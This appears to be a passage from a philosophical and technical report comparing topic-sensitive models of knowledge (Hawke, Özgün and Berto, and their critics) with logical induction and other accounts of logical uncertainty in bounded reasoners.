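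The other option is to redefine knowledge. Hawke, Özgün and Berto break each sentence into basic conjunctive parts. "p and q and not r" has the parts p, q and "not r", while "p or q" has only itself as a part. The agent knows a sentence when she knows each of its parts in some frame. She can then know the axioms in one frame and the disjunction about Goldbach in another without knowing the conjecture. They define knowledge this way only for sentences built from ordinary atomic sentences with "not", "and" and "or", and leave open how to extend the definition to sentences about knowledge.

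This repair does not cover an agent who has the axioms and the disjunction in a single frame. Hawke and colleagues suggest that people reach this state only by drawing the inferences that unify the two pieces of knowledge. If so, putting a triviality into the same frame as the axioms could be as hard as proving Goldbach's Conjecture. Yet in their formal system, an agent can add any true sentence to a frame in one step.

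### The 113 guests

Hawke and colleagues also give a simpler example of someone who fails to know a consequence. She can know that 113 guests attended a ball without knowing that the number of guests is prime, though the second follows a priori from the first. They add that she might fail to know this even if she fully grasps the topic of primeness. But their own clauses rule this out when her grasp of that topic and her knowledge of the number belong to the same frame.

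Let g be "113 guests attended" and r "the number of guests is prime". At first the agent knows g in frame i, which lacks the topic of r, so she does not know r. Then someone explains prime numbers to her, and she learns "r or not r" in the same frame. This sentence is true at every world in W, the set of all worlds. With maximal update, in which the agent keeps all her old information, the frame changes as follows:

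- Its topic becomes t(i) ⊕ t(r).
- Its set of open worlds becomes v(i) ∩ W, which is just v(i).

The open worlds are the same as before, so g is true at all of them. Since g entails r, r is true at all of them too, and the frame now includes r's topic. By the definition of knowledge, she knows that the number is prime, though she has not tried dividing 113 by anything.

Other ways of updating don't avoid this. If she still knows g in frame i after the lesson, then g is true at every world the frame leaves open, and so is r. Under minimal update, she doesn't come to know that the number is prime, but only because reopening every world removes from the frame her knowledge that there were 113 guests.

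A defender could put her knowledge of the number in one frame and her grasp of primeness in another. But she may know exactly how many guests came while she wonders whether that number is prime. The defender would have to say that she has both in mind but hasn't merged them. The separate frames alone would then explain her ignorance, without any appeal to the topic of primeness.

### Trefoil knots

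The two topics can't go in separate frames when a single known sentence contains both. Rossi and Rosenkranz, in *Topic-sensitivity and the hyperintensionality of knowledge* (2025), build their objection on such a sentence. They display a trefoil knot, which they name Shapy. Trefoil knots are necessarily chiral, meaning they can't be turned into their own mirror images. Someone who recognises a trefoil knot may not know this, and finding out takes expert testimony, serious mathematics or demanding mental rotation.

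The argument works whenever φ entails ψ. Every world where φ is true is then also a world where ψ is true, so "φ or ψ" is true at the same worlds as ψ. Its topic also includes the topic of ψ:

|φ ∨ ψ| = |φ| ∪ |ψ| = |ψ|

t(ψ) ≤ t(φ) ⊕ t(ψ) = t(φ ∨ ψ)

If φ entails ψ, then by closure under on-topic entailment, whoever knows "φ or ψ" knows ψ. Being a trefoil knot entails being chiral, so anyone who knows that Shapy is a trefoil knot or chiral knows that it is chiral. She also knows that if Shapy is a trefoil knot, it is chiral. Someone who knows that Shapy is a trefoil knot but doesn't grasp chirality knows neither. The disjunction is weaker than the claim that Shapy is a trefoil knot, yet knowing it gives the agent more knowledge about chirality.

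Rossi and Rosenkranz aim mainly at Berto and Hawke's article *Knowability Relative to Information* (2021), which asks what an agent is in a position to know given her total information. But they repeat the argument for the 2020 system and explain why its other resources don't help:

- The inference from the disjunction to chirality takes place within one frame, so it holds in every frame, however little topology the agent knows there.
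- Defeasibility concerns what happens when the agent learns something, and the puzzle arises before she learns anything new.
- The conjunction repair does not apply, because the sentence is a disjunction. Its only basic conjunctive part is itself.

They also argue that the result would be unacceptable even if the agent were a perfect logician, because expert logicians are not automatically experts in topology. Hawke and colleagues can't assume perfect logicians anyway, since their problem concerns arbitrary agents.

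### Do impossible worlds solve the problem?

An impossible world where Shapy is a trefoil knot but not chiral blocks the inference. The disjunction is true there and "Shapy is chiral" is false, so an agent whose frame leaves this world open can know the disjunction without knowing that Shapy is chiral. Rossi and Rosenkranz consider the objection that "trefoil knot" can't have its usual meaning if the model includes such a world. They note that the defender can reply that only the possible worlds matter to a sentence's meaning.

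Hawke, Özgün and Berto themselves object that impossible worlds only move the problem. Even with these worlds in the model, an agent who knows φ and grasps the topic of ψ knows ψ whenever ψ is true at every world where φ is true. This is fine for "Jane and Jill are sisters" and "Jane and Jill are siblings", because the definition of a sibling makes the connection obvious. But something has to guarantee that every remaining connection is as obvious. Choosing the worlds to fit intuitions about what people know would be reverse engineering, and that choice, rather than the theory of topics, would then explain the agent's ignorance.

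Rossi and Rosenkranz make this argument against the 2021 account, and part of it depends on that account's details. In the 2021 account, a function selects the worlds that the agent's total information leaves open. On a natural interpretation of this function, evidence that Shapy is a trefoil knot may carry the information that it is chiral, even if the agent can't realise this. The 2020 system has no such function and just assigns each frame a set of open worlds. But the general demand for a guarantee also applies to the 2020 system, because the derivation of closure under on-topic entailment is the same whether or not the worlds are possible.

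### Bjerring and Skipper's objections

Bjerring and Skipper, in *Hyperintensionality and Topicality* (2024), criticise Berto's book *Topics of Thought* (2022). Their objections affect the 2020 system to different degrees.

The objection that applies most directly concerns sentences built from p and the logical connectives that are equivalent to p but too complicated for anyone to recognise as equivalent. They have the same intension and topic as p, so whoever believes p believes all of them. A simple example is p preceded by a thousand negations. Rossi and Rosenkranz describe a machine that produces harder examples by repeatedly replacing φ with the equivalent "(φ ⊃ ξ) ⊃ φ", using a new sentence ξ each time. In the 2020 system, an agent who knows φ in a frame that includes the topics of all the added sentences also knows the result, however long it gets.

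Appealing to ignorance about words is a weaker defence here than it was for the beginning logic student. Bjerring and Skipper point out that someone with basic training in logic knows what every connective means but may still be unable to see that two long sentences are equivalent. One could reply that her knowledge of "not" is in one frame and her knowledge of "and" is in another, but Bjerring and Skipper doubt that this strategy works in general and ask Berto for the details.

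"Cicero was a great orator" and "Tully was a great orator" are about the same man, and Bjerring and Skipper read Berto as giving them the same topic. Closure under on-topic entailment then implies that anyone who knows one knows the other, even if she doesn't know that Cicero is Tully. Berto could say that she knows both without realising it, or he could let topics depend on what an agent knows, an option Bjerring and Skipper think deserves consideration. The objection applies to the 2020 system only if the two sentences have the same topic there. The system's formal rules allow two atomic sentences that are true at the same worlds to have different topics, and Hawke and colleagues don't say what topics are.

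The last objection concerns scepticism. Berto and Hawke reject closure under strict implication partly so that a person can know that she has hands without knowing that she is not a brain in a vat. But their 2021 account accepts closure under known implication, relative to fixed total information. Bjerring and Skipper argue that she can also know that if she has hands, she is not a brain in a vat. She would then be in a position to know that she is not one. The argument works against the 2020 system only if she knows both premises in the same frame. The objection matters less there because Hawke and colleagues don't base their case on avoiding scepticism.

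### Silva's repair

In *Question-relative knowledge for minimally rational agents*, Silva (2024) takes up the suggestion to add impossible worlds. In her models, an atomic sentence can be true, false, both or neither at a world, but "not", "and" and "or" follow fixed rules. A conjunction is true only where both conjuncts are, so these worlds have more structure than Priest's.

For Silva, a topic is a question, and a question divides worlds according to which answer is true at them. "Is p the case?" separates worlds where p is true from worlds where p is false, and leaves out worlds where p is neither or both. An agent knows a sentence relative to a question when the sentence is true at every accessible world that the question doesn't leave out. She knows it outright when she knows it relative to at least one question.

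Silva models the Goldbach case with two worlds, a possible one where the conjecture is true and an impossible one where it is false. The agent's knowledge rules out neither. The question whether the conjecture is true has an answer at both worlds, and the disjunction is true at both, so the agent knows the disjunction but not the conjecture. A similar model handles the trefoil case by including an impossible world where Shapy is a trefoil knot but not chiral. Rossi and Rosenkranz's question about what justifies the choice of worlds still applies.

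The definition also has a gap. Silva wants agents to be able to know p without knowing "p or q" when q brings in a new topic. But her clause for knowledge relative to a question requires only that the sentence be true at the relevant worlds, and "p or q" is true wherever p is. To get the result she wants, she has to require that the question include the sentence's topic. She adds a condition of this kind when she adapts Berto's 2022 account.

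Silva acknowledges that her main model combines separate pieces of knowledge automatically, so anyone who knows p and knows q also knows "p and q". In a lottery of 1,000 tickets where ticket 901 wins, for example, someone might know of each of the first 900 tickets that it will lose without knowing that all 900 will lose. She also acknowledges that, in the model, new knowledge never destroys old knowledge. She proposes to fix this by letting the accessible worlds change with the question, and she suggests borrowing separate frames from Hawke and colleagues to stop knowledge from combining automatically, though she leaves a full solution for later work. For the thousand negations, she resorts to an explanation based on ignorance about words.

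## How does the proposal relate to work on logical uncertainty in bounded reasoners?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims that logic or computation settles but the reasoner has not worked out. For example, someone might know that 113 guests came but wonder whether 113 is prime. Philosophers and computer scientists who study logical uncertainty ask how confident a reasoner with limited computation should be in such claims. Hawke and colleagues set this question aside, saying they are not asking "what a computationally bounded agent thereby knows, inferentially or otherwise".

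### Certainty about every logical truth

The question comes from Bayesian theory, which requires a rational person's degrees of confidence to obey the laws of probability. One law is that if A entails B, B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

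In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a weaker requirement, under which people have to be certain of a logical truth only if they know it is one. In 2004 Haim Gaifman sketched a way to assign probabilities to arithmetical statements for reasoners with limited deductive capacity.

Other Bayesians defend omniscience as an ideal that real people only approximate. In one example, Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but she doesn't conclude that she is in danger. This is clearly irrational, and these Bayesians argue that someone who avoided every such mistake would be logically omniscient. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci 2018) replies that Kelly is at fault because she ought to care whether she is in danger. Most consequences of what people believe would only clutter their minds, and nobody is irrational for not calculating faster.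 Dogramaci builds on Hacking's proposal with rules for revising one's confidence over time, for example after finding a proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that rules of this kind don't determine how confident to be in a claim before there is a proof. Yet people seem to have evidence about unproved claims. For example, when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two.

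### Agents smaller than their world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) list logical uncertainty among the open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Because such an agent is smaller than its world, it might know the exact laws of physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out only roughly what follows from them. This also makes ordinary evidence hard to use, since an agent can't test a hypothesis without knowing what the hypothesis predicts.

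Demski and Garrabrant explain why an agent cannot handle logical uncertainty by starting with probabilities for mathematical claims and updating them by Bayes' rule after each new proof. An extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. So whatever computable probabilities the agent starts with, they swing wildly as it learns more theorems instead of settling down.

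The usual argument for the laws of probability fails too. The argument is that anyone who violates them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets on which she is sure to lose money overall. But a bookmaker who has proved something that she hasn't can make a Dutch book against her anyway. One solution is to consider only the bets that a bookmaker with limited computation could find, and logical induction develops this idea.

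### Logical induction

In Garrabrant and colleagues' framework, each mathematical sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's confidence in φ on day n, written ℙₙ(φ), is the price at which the reasoner has to buy and sell that share. A slow process of deduction proves theorems, and Dₙ is the set of sentences it has proved by day n.

A trader is a program that takes the prices so far and outputs what to buy and sell. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that respects "not", "and" and "or" and agrees with Dₙ. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all these assignments, its losses stay below some fixed amount but its gains have no limit. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day.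 A trader that buys one share a day makes 50 cents a day once the sentence is proved, and so exploits the market. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that computable logical inductors exist. Their algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders, limits their budgets and combines their orders into those of one large trader. Each day it looks for prices at which this large trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the framework requires traders' orders to vary continuously with prices. Without this requirement, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" might have no stable price, because traders would buy it below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, where it is false.

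Several guarantees follow from the criterion:

- The price of each sentence converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If a price swung back and forth forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.
- If an efficient program can write out a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, then ℙₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long their proofs are.
- If exactly one of several sentences is provably true, and efficient programs can list such groups of sentences, the prices within each group come to add up to about 1.
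- If a list of sentences looks random to every efficient method, and a proportion p of them are true, then ℙₙ(φₙ) approaches p.

Convergence alone would be easy to achieve, since a reasoner could give every sentence probability 0 and change this to 1 on finding a proof. The second guarantee is more impressive, because the prices become accurate before the proofs are found. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest. In a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), they call their result a partial solution.

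### The trouble with long-run guarantees

A trader can gain only a finite amount in a finite number of days, so the prices on the first million days can be absurd without violating the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable function bounds how long theorems take to reach a high price. If there were one, a program could use it to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which is impossible for theories as rich as arithmetic. Their algorithm is far too slow to use, and it cannot concentrate on a question that someone wants answered. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires.

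Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, look for probabilities that give every theorem of arithmetic probability 1 and add up correctly for sentences that provably exclude each other. The best they can construct are computable only in the limit. A procedure produces numbers that eventually approach the right probability, but no one can tell at any stage how close they are. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless in practice. They note that statisticians also rely on limits, but know something about how quickly their methods converge.

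This criticism applies to the limiting prices of a logical inductor, which satisfy both of Mercier and colleagues' conditions. The daily prices are different because a computer can calculate each in finite time, but they can violate the laws of probability.

### Bets on π

Logical inductors assign probabilities but don't make decisions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) develop a theory of choice for agents who are not logically omniscient. In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment x, which varies from round to round, and an option that pays the value of a distant binary digit of π. She also estimates in each round what she will receive.

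The theory requires that, in the long run, an agent's estimates not exceed her rewards on average. It also requires her to consider hypotheses, each of which recommends a choice and predicts a reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than she estimates, she must keep testing it, and she can go on rejecting it only if its actual rewards fall short of its predictions by a total that grows without limit.

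One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises x. That payment is always x, so her estimates must eventually be at least x. Another recommends the digit and promises slightly less than ½. If she can't predict the digits, choosing the digit earns her ½ on average, which is more than the hypothesis promises, so her estimates must also approach at least ½. Since she can't overestimate in the long run, she has to earn the larger of x and ½ on average. She must therefore choose the digit almost always when x is below ½ and the sure payment almost always when x is above ½.

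The reasoner can still bet badly at first. Oesterheld and colleagues say that people could not, in practice, use any theory to work out what odds to accept on Goldbach's Conjecture.

A program that meets an unfamiliar program may need some confidence that the other will cooperate before it can prove anything about the other's behavior. In *Math for AI safety* (2026), Levine presents logical induction as one way to provide that confidence.

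### A distant digit in both models

Suppose the Nth decimal digit of π is 7, where N is enormous. As with Goldbach's Conjecture, anyone in the unrefined topic model who knows in some frame that the digit is 7 or not 7 also knows that it is 7. Adding impossible worlds where the digit is something else avoids this result, but the model still doesn't determine whether an agent should consider 7 likelier than 3.

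For a logical inductor, s belongs to a list of sentences about more and more distant digits. If no efficient method can distinguish the digits from random ones, the probabilities that the inductor assigns along this list approach 0.1. This guarantee covers the list as a whole, so the inductor can still assign a probability far from 0.1 to a sentence about a particular digit for a while.

| Sentence | Unrefined topic model | Topic model with impossible worlds | Logical inductor |
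|---|---|---|---|
| "It is 7 or it is not" | Known | Known | Price near 1 |
| "It is 7", before the calculation | Known | Can be unknown | Price near 0.1 |
| "It is 7", after the calculation | Known | Known once she learns it | Price approaches 1 |

Oesterheld and colleagues did not know of any proof that guessing the nth digit of π better than chance takes at least on the order of n steps.

### Knowledge and confidence

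The two literatures seem to have developed separately. *Logical Induction* appeared three years before Hawke and colleagues' paper, which Oesterheld and colleagues do not cite. The comparison in this section is this report's own.

Hawke and colleagues describe what else a person must know, given what they already know, while logical induction is a standard for good reasoning. Someone who feels sure for no reason that a distant digit of π is 9 is reasoning badly, but the topic model cannot express what is wrong with that reasoning. Logical induction does not satisfy the Lower Bound. On a given day, a logical inductor can assign a higher probability to "Jones and Smith are late" than to "Jones is late", though the criterion ensures that such mistakes don't last.

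The two approaches also deal with different kinds of ignorance. William III lacked the concept of nuclear war, whereas a logical inductor has a price for every sentence of its language from the start. These prices don't depend on subject matter. A trader can profit from a difference between the prices of φ and "not not φ" without knowing what φ means. A sentence with a thousand negations in front of it can therefore temporarily have a different price from the original, although the two have the same content in the topic model.

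Only logical induction accounts for time and computation. A computer can check almost instantly that 113 is prime, but it can't feasibly compute the value of a sufficiently distant digit of π. The topic model treats both facts as necessary truths and does not distinguish between them.

Logical induction can also represent something like Beth's change of mind about Theorem 1, which the topic model can't. Suppose shares in Theorem 1 and Theorem 2 each cost 90 cents when the deductive process proves that the theorems are not both true. A trader can then sell one share of each for a total of $1.80 and pay out at most $1. If the prices stayed there, the trader could repeat this forever, so at least one price must fall.

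Some of the truth assignments in logical induction can make a false arithmetical sentence true, like the impossible worlds that Hawke and colleagues consider adding. Rossi and Rosenkranz ask what justifies the choice of impossible worlds. In logical induction, the answer is that the assignments remaining on day n are those that agree with the theorems proved so far. But even if a frame of mind left such assignments open, an agent would still know every sentence that restated something she knew in a more complicated way without introducing a new topic.

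### Steps of reasoning and degrees of confidence

Bjerring and Skipper's *A Dynamic Solution to the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2019) lies between the two approaches. In their logic, if a conclusion follows from an agent's beliefs in n steps of reasoning, she can come to believe it after n steps. The model therefore accounts for the effort of inference, but it doesn't specify how confident someone should be about a digit of π before she has finished calculating it.

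Adding degrees of confidence to a logic of knowledge is a substantial change. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four ways to avoid omniscience: listing the sentences an agent knows, awareness logic, impossible worlds, and an algorithm that computes what she knows. If the agent may rule out every possible world, all four can represent someone who knows any finite list of sentences and nothing else. In awareness logic, for example, every sentence is then trivially true at all the worlds she leaves open, so she knows exactly the sentences she is aware of.

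If an agent has to leave at least one possible world open, the approaches no longer agree. In awareness logic and in models with impossible worlds, she can't know a contradiction, because everything she knows must be true at that possible world. She can still know one if her knowledge is given by a list or an algorithm. Halpern and Pucella consider this difference especially relevant to probability, because an agent's probabilities have to add up to 1 and so can't be spread over an empty set of worlds.

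In the topic model, a frame always leaves the actual world open, so it is never empty. But the sentence s is true at every possible world in a frame, so any assignment of probabilities to those worlds would give s a probability of 1. The frame's topic could determine whether the agent has any degree of confidence in s, but not what that degree is. Giving s a probability of 0.1 would require adding impossible worlds where the digit is not 7 and assigning them a total probability of 0.9.
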